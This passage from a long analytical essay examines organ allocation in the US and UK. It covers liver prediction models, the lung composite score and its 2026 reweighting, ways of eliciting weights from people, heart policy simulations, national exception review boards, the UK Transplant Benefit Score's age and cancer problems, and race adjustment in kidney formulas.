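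The network chose MELD 3.0 instead, for which the estimated benefit was at least 20 deaths a year. Dale and colleagues explain that MELD 3.0 was easier to understand and verify, and they note that a model trained on past records may reproduce disparities in those records. (Clinicians do sometimes accept software that they can't follow. Anagnostides and colleagues give the example of kidney exchange, in which complex algorithms match living donors with other people's intended recipients.)

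*Validation Of The Optimized Prediction Of Mortality (Opom) Machine Learning Model* (Lau, Xie and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of OPOM on 2,376 patients in Toronto, although Dale and colleagues also say that only OPOM's developers had validated it. OPOM performed modestly better than the existing scores, with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 for MELD and 0.78 for MELD with sodium.

Lau and colleagues also report an accuracy of 90%, but the model identified only 34.6% of the cases in which a patient died or dropped out, and 39.6% of its warnings were correct. These figures imply that death or dropout followed in about 8.5% of the cases, so predicting that no patient would die or drop out would have been about 91.5% accurate. AUC is a fairer measure for allocation because allocation depends on the order of patients and needs no cut-off.

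The Toronto test left out patients with liver cancer, the largest group with exceptions, so it doesn't show that OPOM could replace exception points. The model's aim also involves a value judgement, that death and removal from the list are equally bad. Someone who thinks removal should count for less would rank cancer patients differently.

It is still unclear whether newer liver models prioritise patients better than MELD. The review *The applications of artificial intelligence in liver transplantation* found 17 articles on using machine learning for this purpose. Several reported large gains over MELD, but the samples were often small. One study had 193 candidates, of whom nine died. With so few deaths, a flexible model can fit the data almost perfectly by chance and then predict poorly for patients at another hospital.

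### Composite scores for lungs

US lung allocation shows what happens when an organ system publishes its weights. Since 2023, each candidate has had a Composite Allocation Score:

score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is the candidate's rating on one factor, and each w is the maximum points for that factor. The maximums add up to 100. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* lists up to 25 points for expected survival on the waiting list for a year. Other points reflect the expected results of the transplant, traits that make a patient hard to match, such as blood type or short stature, and the difficulty of getting the lungs to the patient.

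In 2026, the network raised the maximum for that last factor, placement efficiency, from 10 points to 15. It cut the weight of every other factor proportionally, according to HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect*. Each of the other maximums therefore shrank to 85/90 of its old value, so 25 points for survival on the list would become 23.6.

This small shift in the weights can change who comes first. Suppose a nearby patient earns 90% of the placement points and 50% of the others, while a distant, sicker patient earns 40% of the placement points and 56% of the others. The distant patient leads 54.4 to 54 under the old weights, but the nearby patient leads 56 to 53.6 under the new ones.

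HRSA wanted the change because out-of-sequence lung allocation had risen after the composite score was introduced. Shorter distances should make lungs easier to place in order. But the network's lung committee unanimously opposed the change, according to the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patient group. It argued that out-of-sequence allocation of lungs had largely resolved itself, and that modelling had shown more deaths on the waiting list, particularly among hard-to-match patients.

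The network used an emergency procedure to introduce the new weights in May, and HRSA took public comments on them until 3 July. The Lung Transplant Foundation reports that the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation criticised both the evidence and the procedure. Even when a score stops reviewers from favouring one patient, a board can still move a whole category of patients up or down the list at once, although its decision is public and a surgeon's telephone call is not.

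Composite scores also haven't eliminated exceptions. According to HRSA, when the weights changed, the network recalculated every lung candidate's score but kept the approved exceptions, adjusting them proportionately. Scoring everyone with the same formula doesn't give them the same chance of a transplant, either. RT Magazine reports that a study of 3,917 candidates at 61 hospitals found fewer donor lungs effectively available to patients in the West than in parts of the Midwest and South.

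The network planned similar scores for other organs. The leaders of its heart committee told The Hospitalist in 2023 that under such a score "no single factor will decide an organ match". But HRSA directed the network to pause related work on composite scores until it had dealt with out-of-sequence allocation. In October 2026 the network still allocated hearts using the 2018 statuses, although the OPTN/SRTR annual report calls for more precise definitions and better separation of patients by risk.

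### Asking people for the weights

The network used the analytic hierarchy process to help set the lung weights. In this method, participants compare two factors at a time and say how much more important one is than the other. Suppose a participant says urgency is three times as important as survival after the transplant and six times as important as ease of placement, and survival is twice as important as placement. The weights are in the ratio 6:2:1, or 67%, 22% and 11%. If the answers are inconsistent, the method calculates compromise weights.

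Ranking ten factors in pairs requires 45 comparisons, which is a lot to ask of a volunteer. Anagnostides and colleagues add that participants have to compare two factors as if all else were equal, although the factors are often correlated in real patients.

Participants may also answer strategically. Small rural hospitals gain if organs travel further, and big urban hospitals gain if organs stay close, so their staff have reasons to exaggerate in opposite directions. In a tentative survey for a heart score, participants gave 13.9% of the weight to whether a candidate had once been a living donor. Anagnostides and colleagues think it should have no weight if the aim is to do the most good for patients now waiting, though rewarding donors could bring in more organs later.

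They cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under any non-dictatorial rule that can choose among three or more options. The theorem doesn't show that this happens often. A survey with many participants from different kinds of hospital may be hard for any one group to skew, but a survey dominated by large hospitals would be biased even if every participant answered honestly.

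### Learning from moral choices

Researchers can infer weights from people's choices between patients instead of asking for the weights directly. Freedman and colleagues (2020) did this for kidney exchange in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. They asked volunteers to choose between fictional patients, estimated how strongly people favoured each type of patient, and used the estimates to break ties between otherwise equally good sets of matches.

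A standard model of such choices is

P(choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B)/σ))

Here u is the value the person places on giving each patient the kidney, and σ measures how erratic the person's choices are. When σ is large, the person sometimes picks the patient they value less. Researchers estimate the values from many answers, and the software always picks the patient with the higher estimated value. In effect, it does what the person would do without lapses of attention or changes of mood.

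This correction assumes that reversals are mistakes. Some of Keswani and colleagues' participants seemed to be still working out what they thought. If so, averaging their early and late answers would mix a considered view with one they had abandoned. The method also leaves in any consistent prejudice, since a steady dislike of drinkers looks the same in the data as a moral principle.

Combining many people's answers is a harder problem. In Boerstler and colleagues' study, answers about one hard pair of patients split 63% to 37%. A rule based on the average would always choose the patient the majority favored, so the minority's view would never affect a decision between two such patients. A lottery with 63% odds would reflect the split, but identical cases would then have different outcomes, which automation was supposed to prevent. Correcting for error doesn't resolve this conflict between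 consistency and representing the minority, because much of the disagreement reflects lasting differences in values.

Anagnostides and colleagues object to asking people to choose between pairs of patients at all. Someone who would give a heart to one patient over another can't be expected to work out how a rule based on that choice would affect the waiting list in a year's time. Anagnostides and colleagues would instead ask the public about aims, such as how to balance years of life against fairness between groups, and let a computer find the policy that best achieves them. But people may not know what they think of an aim until they see its effects. Someone might favour maximising years of life, then change their mind on learning how often this passes over older patients.

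### Policies optimised by computer

Anagnostides, Sollie and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation*, show what optimisation could look like. They built a simulator from US heart records and used a simple aim:

gain = predicted years with this heart − predicted years without a transplant

Each heart goes to the compatible patient who would gain the most years of life from it. Suppose one patient would live 12 years with the heart and 4 without it, and another would live 9 years with it and half a year without it. The second patient gets the offer, because the gain is 8.5 years rather than 8. The UK's Transplant Benefit Score for livers works in a similar way.

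The table adds up their results for January to March 2019.

| Policy | Years of life gained in simulation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Current tiers | 3,052 | |
| Current tiers, with ties broken by predicted gain | 3,358 | +10% |
| Current tiers, without transplants predicted to shorten life | 3,820 | +25% |
| Current tiers with both changes | 4,347 | +42% |
| Largest predicted gain first | 4,599 | +51% |

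In the simulation, keeping the present system's tiers and making two amendments achieved 84% of the improvement.

The size of the improvement is doubtful, though, because the simulator scored each policy using the same predictions that the new policy was designed to maximise. Suppose two patients would each gain 8 years, but the model predicts 10 for one and 6 for the other. The policy picks the first, and the simulator counts a gain of 10 years instead of 8. Such errors matter because the model for survival after a transplant had a C-index of only 0.60. (The C-index resembles AUC but measures how often the model correctly predicts which of two patients survives longer.) The simulation also assumed that patients who had received a heart in reality, but not under the new policy, stayed stable after their records ran out.

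More sophisticated policies added little. Patients with blood type AB can accept a heart from any donor, while those with type O need one from a type O donor, so it can make sense to save some type O hearts for type O patients. Allowing for this added 31 years a month, or about 1.6%. Holding up to five suitable donors for as long as two days and then choosing the best set of matches added about 2%.

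Hospitals' refusals made a bigger difference. The simulated gain rose by roughly 23% when hospitals had to accept every offer. Such a requirement would remove one of the main forms of human discretion, but the simulation doesn't show whether a surgeon refused a heart because of a defect missing from the records. In the simulation, an accepted heart does as well as the data predict.

### Allowing for how hospitals respond

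Using 756,299 past examples, the simulator predicts which offers hospitals will accept, and does so well, with an AUC of 0.895. But those hospitals were responding to the rules and penalties of the time. Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) found that hospitals accept slightly more hearts in May, just after a reporting window closes in April. One possible reason is that they put off risky operations until the new period, when they have more time to make up for a bad result. A policy trained on such records would reproduce this pattern even if it had nothing to do with the hearts.

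They therefore propose policies that account for incentives. In the notation of strategic classification, the designer would choose a scoring rule f to get the best outcome, given that a hospital with a patient whose true data are x will report the data x′ that maximise

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where c is the cost of making the patient's data differ from the truth. For example, suppose an unnecessary balloon pump becomes worthwhile for a hospital once it earns 6 points. A model trained on past records might award 10, because patients with pumps used to be sicker. An incentive-aware designer might award 5. The score would then fit the old records less well, but hospitals would have no reason to use the pump for points, so it would remain a useful sign of illness.

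Anagnostides and colleagues suggest addressing refusals with a credit system that rewards hospitals for accepting more organs, which they consider more realistic than compulsory acceptance. They also want hospitals to follow objective criteria when they add patients to the list or remove them. Their paper is a research agenda and doesn't test any of these policies. The earlier simulation doesn't model manipulation, so its gain of 51% assumes that hospitals would keep treating and reporting patients as they did under the old rules.

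## What happened when human discretion was reduced?

The US transplant network has reduced human discretion several times, with mixed results. When it stopped giving priority to liver patients in intensive care, the share of recipients from intensive care fell by almost half. After a single national board took over liver exceptions, reviewers denied more requests and fewer patients received livers through exceptions. But a national board for children's hearts did not make exceptions match medical risk, and adult heart exceptions rose steeply after a reform partly meant to reduce them.

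Other things changed at the same time as each reform, so simple before-and-after comparisons can mislead. Digitale (2024), in *Ongoing problems with kids’ heart transplant waitlists found in Stanford Medicine-led studies*, reports that a child's risk of dying on the heart transplant waitlist fell from 21% to 13% over about 25 years. The network changed its ranking rules in 2006 and 2016, but the decline was gradual, with no sharp drop after either change, and the Stanford researchers attribute it to better medical care.

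### Intensive care and the liver list

Before 1 March 2002, liver patients in intensive care ranked above all others, however sick the others were. Snyder, in *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market*, repeats allegations that patients supposedly in intensive care at a Chicago hospital spent weekends at home. One was reportedly at a restaurant when the hospital found a liver. On 1 March, MELD replaced the old criteria, and being in intensive care no longer affected a patient's priority.

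Snyder, an economist, compared all US liver transplants in the year before the change with those in the year after. He separated areas with one transplant centre from areas where several competed for the same livers.

| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients from intensive care, one centre | 13.8% | 10.4% |
| Recipients from intensive care, several centres | 26.8% | 14.1% |
| Average MELD of those recipients, one centre | 29.4 | 30.7 |
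| Average MELD of those recipients, several centres | 26.0 | 31.3 |

Nationally, the share of recipients who came from intensive care fell from 24.4% (about 1,270 people) to 13.4% (about 720). Recipients were slightly sicker on average after the change, so better health can't explain the drop.

The share fell by 12.7 percentage points where centres competed and by 3.4 where they didn't, a difference of about 9 points. This method, called difference in differences, removes the effect of anything that changed equally everywhere, such as a national trend away from intensive care.

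Part of the drop would have happened even if hospitals had admitted just as many patients to intensive care. As with balloon pumps, patients make up a smaller share of recipients once they stop going first. This effect would be larger where livers are scarcer, and those areas may also have more centres. Snyder adjusted for scarcity and still found that each additional centre went with a further drop of 3 to 5 points. The scores before the reform also suggest manipulation, because intensive-care recipients were less sick in areas with competing centres. (He cautions that such areas may differ in other ways, so the study doesn't prove that competition caused the behaviour.)

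Surprisingly, the manipulation doesn't seem to have sent many livers to the wrong patients. If it had, ending it should have raised recipients' MELD scores most where centres competed. Snyder found no such pattern, and his estimate rules out an extra rise of more than about 0.7 points per additional centre. He infers that competing hospitals each put their sickest patients in intensive care, which left the order much as it would have been anyway. The main benefit of the reform may therefore have been fewer unnecessary stays in intensive care. (The UK's liver formula stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital in May 2023, according to NHS Blood and Transplant.)

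After the reform, hospitals could still raise a patient's priority through exceptions. Exceptions for conditions other than liver cancer nearly doubled between 2002 and 2008, so discretion over exceptions at least partly replaced discretion over intensive care.

### One board for liver exceptions

On 14 May 2019, the National Liver Review Board replaced the eleven regional boards, whose denial rates had varied widely. Written policy set more of the criteria and scores than before, and software approved requests that met them. Three specialist panels reviewed the rest: one for adults with liver cancer, one for adults with other conditions and one for children.

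The *National Liver Review Board Two Year Post-Acuity Implementation Report* (Foutz, 2022) compared two years under the regional boards with two years under the national one.

| | May 2017 to May 2019 | February 2020 to February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First requests | 12,491 | 10,083 |
| Approved by software | 20.3% | 32.1% |
| Approved in total | 88.2% | 80.9% |
| Denied | 6.3% | 16.1% |
| Median decision time (including renewals) | 5.02 days | 3.73 days |
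| Adult recipients with an exception | 31.7% | 18.0% |

Of the 10,083 first requests, software approved 3,239 and hospitals withdrew 76 before a panel received them. Reviewers denied 24% of the remaining 6,768, compared with 8% of those that reached reviewers in the earlier period. We'd expect some increase because software had approved more of the easy cases, but that can't explain why denials also rose as a share of all requests.

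Automation reduced the reviewers' workload even more for renewals, which hospitals must file every 90 days. Software approved 26% of renewals in the first period and 69% in the second, after a change in September 2020 made more liver-cancer renewals eligible for automatic approval. The combined number of first requests and renewals needing human review halved, from about 21,300 to 10,600. Approvals by default fell from 323 to 8.

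In October 2021, the network updated its written criteria for exceptions for portopulmonary hypertension (high pressure in the lung's arteries caused by liver disease). *National Liver Review Board Enhancements Monitoring* (Howell and Schumacher, 2025) reports that reviewers received 51 of the 128 renewal requests for this diagnosis in the two and a half years before the update, and 5 of 111 in the two and a half years after. They denied three in each period, so reviewing by hand the requests that no longer went to them had almost never changed the result.

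Written guidance had less effect when people still had to apply it. The network revised its guidance on polycystic liver disease, in which cysts enlarge the liver, but software could not approve requests from these patients. Among patients who needed only a liver, reviewers denied 35% of first requests before the revision and 34% after. The share of denials in which at least one reviewer cited the guidance or criteria rose from 45% to 64%. But each period had only about 50 denials, and regional boards had handled many of the earlier cases.

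The national board also left the relative gap between regions about the same. Before the change, the share of liver recipients with an exception for something other than liver cancer ranged from 11.3% to 22.7% across regions. Afterwards it ranged from 4.1% to 8.3%, so the highest region still had about twice the rate of the lowest. Since all regions now had the same board, the remaining differences probably came from their patients and their hospitals' requests, with some chance variation in the smaller regions.

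### Did patients do better?

Foutz also reports how often patients died or became too sick for a transplant, and how often they received one. The table gives both per 100 patient-years of waiting. (One patient waiting for a year is one patient-year.)

| | Died or too sick, before | Died or too sick, after | Transplants, before | Transplants, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver-cancer exception | 17.9 | 17.3 | 69.7 | 57.3 |
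| Other exception | 13.9 | 18.1 | 91.2 | 105.0 |
| No exception | 17.5 | 18.4 | 49.4 | 70.6 |
| First request denied | 10.0 | 20.1 | 35.6 | 38.0 |

In the first period, patients with exceptions for other conditions were in less danger than patients without exceptions, yet received livers almost twice as fast. In the second period, the two groups were in about the same danger, which is closer to what an exception is supposed to achieve, but patients with exceptions still received livers about 1.5 times as fast.

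More worryingly, the last row shows that patients with a denied request died or became too sick at twice the earlier rate (64 events in 318 patient-years, up from 18 in 180). The ratio of the two rates is 2.0, with a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 3.4. Foutz calls the increase not statistically significant because the two rates' confidence intervals overlap, but intervals can overlap a little even when a difference is unlikely to be chance.

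A board that denies more requests will probably turn down some sicker patients, and a few of those denials may be mistakes. But reviewers are right to deny some very sick patients, such as those whose cancer is too advanced for a transplant to help, so the death rate alone doesn't show which denials were mistakes.

It's also hard to say how much of the change in outcomes came from the board. In February 2020 the network began distributing livers by distance from the donor hospital, and the COVID-19 pandemic covered almost all of the second period. Exceptions also began to give patients lower scores. Under the old schedule, as described by UNOS, a liver-cancer patient's score climbed from 28 to 34 as the hospital renewed the exception. The new system tied the score to the median for recent transplants, and the typical liver-cancer recipient's score fell from 28 to 26.

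The board, or the new scoring that came with it, probably reduced exceptions, because the share of waiting patients with an exception dipped soon after May 2019, before the distribution rules changed or the pandemic began. The new distribution rules are also unlikely to have caused more denials, since reviewers don't decide how far a liver travels. But the rules could easily have affected how fast each group received livers.

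### The cases left for people

If software decides the clear cases, reviewers should be good at judging the unclear ones. The best evidence on whether they are comes from a study of 4,179 liver-cancer requests that UPMC describes. Denied patients had much higher levels of a tumour marker than approved patients, though the average number of tumours hardly differed (1.1 and 1.0).

Scott Biggins, a coauthor who chairs the network's liver committee and leads UPMC's liver transplant programme, concludes that "the automation didn't go too far". The study can't support that conclusion because it left out every request that software approved. Testing it would require checking how the patients in those requests fared and whether reviewers would have denied any of them. The results support his other conclusion, that reviewers tended to deny requests for patients with more aggressive cancers.

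Hospitals can also apply again after a denial. The 4,179 requests concerned only 3,124 patients, so hospitals often applied more than once for the same patient. Between Foutz's two periods, new requests for patients with an earlier denial rose from 389 to 685, and the board approved 56% of those 685. Some of those patients had presumably become sicker or had better paperwork the second time, but others may just have been assigned a more generous panel.

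### Children's hearts

The network planned its national board for children's heart exceptions to "largely mirror" the liver board, according to OPTN (2020). The national board began work in June 2021. Its reviewers were specialists in children's heart transplants, with written guidance for four groups of diagnoses, whereas the earlier regional boards consisted mostly of clinicians who treat adults.

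In *Utilization of Exception Requests After Implementation of the National Heart Review Board*, Harris, Bearl and Wright (2025) read the written case for each of the 591 requests from the board's first 20 months. Only 55% followed the guidance, but the board approved 91% of all requests. For status 1A, the most urgent of the three children's tiers, it approved 97% of requests that followed the guidance and 62% of those that didn't. For status 1B, the next tier, the figures were 98% and 95%, so following the guidance made almost no difference there.

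Decisions about the top tier did become more uniform. Harris and colleagues cite a study by Wright and colleagues (2025), which found that hospitals varied less in their use of status 1A exceptions after the board began work, though regional differences persisted for 1B.

But the exceptions did not match medical risk any better. *Status Exceptions and Misalignment of Medical Urgency in U.S. Pediatric Heart Transplantation* (Ahn, Attia and colleagues, 2026) followed 6,026 children who joined the list between March 2016 and March 2025. Those with exceptions died or deteriorated at 41% of the rate of children who met the standard criteria. The new board made no detectable difference to this gap (P = 0.62), although this doesn't rule out a small improvement.

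Ahn and colleagues also tested how well the list ordered children by risk. With exceptions, the list put the child in more danger first in 69.4% of comparable pairs. It would have done so in 71.3% without them, so the exceptions that reviewers approved made the ranking slightly worse by this measure.

The board therefore seems to have reduced noise without correcting bias. Harris and colleagues propose reducing the number of exceptions by adding groups whose requests almost always succeed, such as very small infants on heart-stimulating drugs, to the standard criteria. But if those infants are in less danger than other children in the top tier, this would also build a misjudgement into the criteria. The network would need to check the risk for each diagnosis first, because some groups could deserve exceptions even if the average risk across all exceptions is low.

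### Why adult heart exceptions rose

The 2018 reform doubled the number of adult heart tiers, partly so that fewer patients would need exceptions, but exceptions became more common. Coemans and colleagues cite a study in which exception requests rose from 3.4% in 2015–2018 to 17.8% in 2018–2021, and the share of heart recipients with an exception rose from 10% to 32%. Ahn and colleagues put exceptions at about 30% to 40% of adult listings.

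Some outcomes did improve after the reform. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* (2026) compared high-urgency patients who were not on ECMO before and after the change. Their waits fell from 71 days to 19 and deaths on the list fell from 19% to 7%, while survival three years after a transplant stayed about the same. The drop in deaths probably came mostly from the shorter waits, because the death rate per day of waiting did not fall. It was roughly 0.27% before the change and 0.37% after. The two groups also differ, since the old top tier and the new top three cover different patients. Moreover, giving some patients hearts sooner can leave others waiting longer.

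Stricter standard criteria may have increased the demand for exceptions. A patient who had qualified for the old top tier but now fell into status 4 had a new reason to apply for one. Liver exceptions similarly grew after 2002, as MELD took over. A precise rule leaves out more patients with unusual cases than a vague one does, and their doctors then look for another way to raise their priority.

Snyder notes that the link between competition and top priority for heart patients, which Scanlon and colleagues found in the 1990s, disappeared after a 1999 reform made the top tier less subjective. Objective criteria can therefore limit manipulation in heart allocation too. But they control only the standard route to the top tier, and their effect depends on how easy they are to get around.

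The exception route became harder for livers in 2019 but stayed easy for adult hearts, because a heart patient gets the higher status as soon as the hospital applies. Under this rule, a stricter board would discourage weak requests much less than if it voted first. Suppose a higher priority is worth 10 units to a patient and the board approves half of all requests. If the board votes first, a request is worth 5 units on average. If the patient moves up first and has a 40% chance of receiving a heart before the vote, the request is worth 7 units (4 from the early transplant, plus half of the remaining 6). If the board approved only 10% of requests, these values would fall to 1 and 4.6.

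Hospitals also seem to risk little if an exception is denied. The network's policy is to report hospitals that transplant patients under exceptions that are later denied, but Ahn and colleagues found no public data on whether the network had investigated the 174 cases they identified or penalised anyone. Transplants before review have become more common since 2018.

If the board reviewed requests first, some heart patients could die waiting for its decision. Ahn and colleagues found that 124 patients, or 1.1%, died or deteriorated before the board received the form, and the number rose to 196 if the review took three more days. These figures understate the risk, because thousands of other patients received hearts during those days and would have had to wait if the board had voted first. The liver board takes a median of 3.73 days, and a status 1 exception patient typically waits only five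 days for a heart, so a heart board would need to decide much faster, at least for the top tier.

Written guidance alone probably won't solve the problem. OPTN's *Guidance and Policy Addressing Adult Heart Allocation* also proposes clearer guidance for hospitals and reviewers on adult requests. But the children's board approved most requests that fell outside its guidance, and guidance on polycystic livers barely changed the denial rate. Written criteria had a clearer effect when they were exact enough for software to apply, though the software only approved requests and left every denial to people.

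These comparisons can't show how much each difference matters, because the liver reform changed the board, the criteria and the value of an exception together. Liver boards had voted on requests before granting priority even when exceptions were growing, so reviewing requests first is not enough by itself. Still, it's hard to see how a board can control access to hearts that surgeons have already transplanted.

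Members of the network's heart committee also agreed in August 2025 that the exception system was under strain, and complained of misuse without consequences (OPTN, 2025). They proposed a national board for adults and review before patients move up. Minutes from July record a suggestion to model the board on the one for children (OPTN, 2025). That would be a doubtful choice if the aim is to match priority to risk. The changes were still being planned in December, according to the agenda for OPTN's *Heart Transplantation Committee* (2025).

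## What errors and unfairness can automated allocation introduce?

An automated ranking can place a whole group of patients too low at every match until someone changes the formula. The clearest example is the UK's national liver score. Fewer patients have died waiting since it began, but for years people with liver cancer rarely received offers under it, and critics say it still gives younger adults too little priority. Race adjustments in US kidney formulas caused similar problems.

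### The UK's Transplant Benefit Score

Until March 2018, UK hospitals received liver offers based on the donor's location, and each hospital chose among its own patients by estimated need (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*). Before this changed, researchers simulated giving livers to the patients in most need, to those likely to do best afterwards, or to those who would gain most. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that, in the simulations, ranking by gain reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life.

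The Transplant Benefit Score measures that gain. It uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* One statistical model predicts how long the patient would live with this particular liver, and another predicts how long the same patient would live without a transplant:

score = expected years alive with this liver − expected years alive without a transplant

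Both predictions cover only the next five years. The software ranks patients across all seven UK liver centres, and the patient with the largest difference between the two predictions gets the first offer.

The scheme covers livers from brain-dead donors. When a donor dies after the heart stops, the liver still goes to a hospital, which picks the patient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* counts 6,623 transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years, and about a quarter of them used livers from donors who died after the heart stopped.

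The same review gives yearly outcomes for adults on the non-urgent list, which the table combines.

| One year after joining the list | Joined 2014–2017 | Joined 2018–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Had a transplant | 67% | 64% |
| Died or became too sick | 11% | 9% |
| Still waiting | 17% | 22% |
| Left for other reasons | 5% | 5% |

Deaths and removals fell even though fewer patients got a liver within the year, so more of the livers probably went to people in danger. Survival a year after the transplant did not change detectably. The drop in deaths and removals was smaller after two years, when 11% of patients had died or become too sick for a transplant, compared with 13% before.

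It's unclear how much of this came from the formula. The UK began sharing livers nationally on the same day, which would have helped very sick patients at hospitals with few local donors. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues suggest national sharing as one explanation and better prediction of who would die without a transplant as another.

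### The five-year limit

Counting only five years makes a large difference to young patients, who may have decades to gain, such as a 30-year-old waiting for the same liver as a 60-year-old.

| | Aged 30 | Aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Years alive in the next five, with the liver | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Years alive in the next five, without it | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| **Score** | **1.1** | **2.4** |
| Total years left, with the liver | 35 | 15 |
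| Total years left, without it | 8 | 3 |
| **Lifetime gain** | **27** | **12** |

The 60-year-old gets the offer, although the 30-year-old would gain more than twice as many years.

Narayanan and colleagues point out that about 85% of recipients survive five years, so predicted survival with a transplant is close to 4.5 years for most groups of patients. Because that number barely varies, subtracting predicted survival without a transplant from it ranks patients mostly by who would die soonest without one. The health service had justified the new score largely by its ability to take survival after the transplant into account.

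In 2015, before the scheme began, a patient group warned that the five-year limit would underestimate how much younger patients stood to gain. The developers chose that limit because longer follow-up data were not readily available.

The order in the table is still defensible, because the 60-year-old is in more danger and the 30-year-old may well live long enough to get another liver. But NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists gaining more years of life from donated livers among the scheme's aims, and a five-year limit is a poor way to pursue that aim.

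Urgency also doesn't seem to explain the whole effect of age. In a 2024 modelling study, Attia and colleagues found that the score predicted more benefit for older patients whose disease was too mild for the normal listing criteria than for many younger patients with severe disease. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, quotes this finding. One possible reason is that older people are more likely to die of causes that a new liver won't prevent. The prediction for life after a transplant should allow for this, but it is based on past recipients, and surgeons will have chosen the fittest of the older ones.

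The problem became widely known in November 2023, when the Financial Times reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions. She had found out about the score by accident. Her liver doctors knew little about it and could not override it or appeal, since the UK's appeals panel rules only on who may join the list. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

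Younger patients can still get livers that hospitals allocate themselves. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose in people in their twenties or thirties. In *NLOS*, its response to a later review of the scheme, the charity calls these livers a lifeline for some patients because doctors can use them to compensate for the score. This discretion, which the UK kept for one kind of donor, has therefore partly offset a fault in the formula it adopted for the other.

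Counting a whole lifetime would favour the young as consistently as the present limit favours the old. Narayanan and colleagues suggest collecting better data, or adjusting the ranking so that recipients' ages match what society thinks is fair, and are less keen on leaving age out. However, data alone cannot settle how much priority a 30-year-old should have.

### When cancer seemed to lengthen life

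The score also contained a mistake that nobody would defend as a value judgment. Attia and colleagues showed in 2023 that it predicted longer survival without a transplant for a patient with liver cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without cancer, which lowered the cancer patient's score. Patients with cancer rarely got livers through the scheme in its first three years.

Narayanan and colleagues trace the error to separate models for patients with and without cancer, built from different data sources. The cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each model could look reasonable by itself, and researchers found the absurd result only when they compared simulated patients.

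A reader's comment below their essay summarises a reply to Attia by Raj and colleagues, who pointed out that young people with cancer have more stable livers and often do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. They also noted that deaths on the waiting list had fallen. Stable livers could explain why cancer patients as a group live longer while waiting, but not why adding cancer to a person's record should improve their predicted survival. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* describes a single model for both groups, which would avoid this problem.

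Figures from NHS Blood and Transplant show that offers to named cancer patients rose after the health service updated the calculation on 4 October 2022.

| Period | Offers to cancer patients | Share of all named offers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 to March 2022 | 67 | 4% |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | 111 | 9% |
| October 2023 to October 2024 | 107 | 9% |
| October 2024 to September 2025 | 59 | 6% |

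The update probably helped, but much of the gain had disappeared by the last year, for reasons that are unclear from the figures. People with liver cancer make up about 18% of adults joining the non-urgent list. Their share of offers doesn't have to match their share of the list, since some are in less immediate danger than other patients.

A simpler error occurred in September 2019, when an update to the health service's kidney and pancreas software also introduced an untested change to the liver scheme. The change altered how many patients appeared by name on the match run and took eight days to remove.

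### The review of the scheme

In an April 2025 statement, the patient groups asked for changes to the age weighting and the five-year limit, and for the score to include quality of life. One patient, who had a transplant at 27, described planning suicide after a couple of years on the waiting list. A score based on survival counts such suffering only if it also shortens life.

According to PSC Support, the draft review agreed with much of this. It recommended that a new score not use age as an unadjusted variable and that it include other measures of need, possibly quality of life, though that lacks validated measures. It also proposed an appeals process and standard exception points for certain diagnoses. The UK may therefore adopt exception points, which OPOM's developers hoped to make unnecessary in the United States.

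NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), in force from October 2025, kept the existing scheme. That December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. Rowe coauthored both of Attia's critical papers. No replacement score appears to have taken effect by late 2026.

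Changes to allocation software can be delayed. PSC Support complains that some changes the liver advisory group had agreed to were still not in place after more than five years.

### Consistent and scattered errors

Statisticians often summarise how wrong a method is with the mean squared error:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the average error, and variance is the square of the spread (standard deviation) around that average. Suppose a committee rates patients' urgency 1 point too high on average, with a spread of 4 points. Its mean squared error, which is the bias squared plus the variance, is 1 + 16 = 17. A formula that always rates urgency 3 points too low has no spread, so its mean squared error is 9 + 0 = 9, which is much better by this measure.

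A formula that underrates every patient by 3 points does no harm, because the order of patients stays the same. Bias does harm when it differs between groups. For example, a formula might be exactly right for 90% of patients and 9 points too low for the other 10%. Its mean squared error is 0.1 × 81 = 8.1, lower than the first formula's 9, but all of the error falls on the same 10% of patients.

Scattered errors also tend to even out over repeated matches. Suppose a patient ought to be first for a liver, and a noisy process gets this right 60% of the time. After three such livers, the patient has a 94% chance of at least one offer. If a formula always places the patient second, the chance is zero, however many livers arrive. (This assumes that the noisy process starts afresh each time. A patient whose exception request fails may have to live with the result for months.)

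But a consistent error is easier to find and correct. Researchers can calculate the UK score for the same patient with and without cancer and compare the results, whereas a committee that knows it is being tested may behave differently. The 2022 update also reached all seven hospitals on the same day. And if a committee's members share a prejudice, its decisions will be both biased and inconsistent.

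### Race in US kidney formulas

US kidney patients can start accumulating waiting time before dialysis once their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below. Laboratories estimate it from creatinine, and a widely used 2009 formula multiplied the result by about 1.16 for Black patients. A Black patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 therefore got 20.9 and could not start accumulating time, while a white patient with the same blood test result could.

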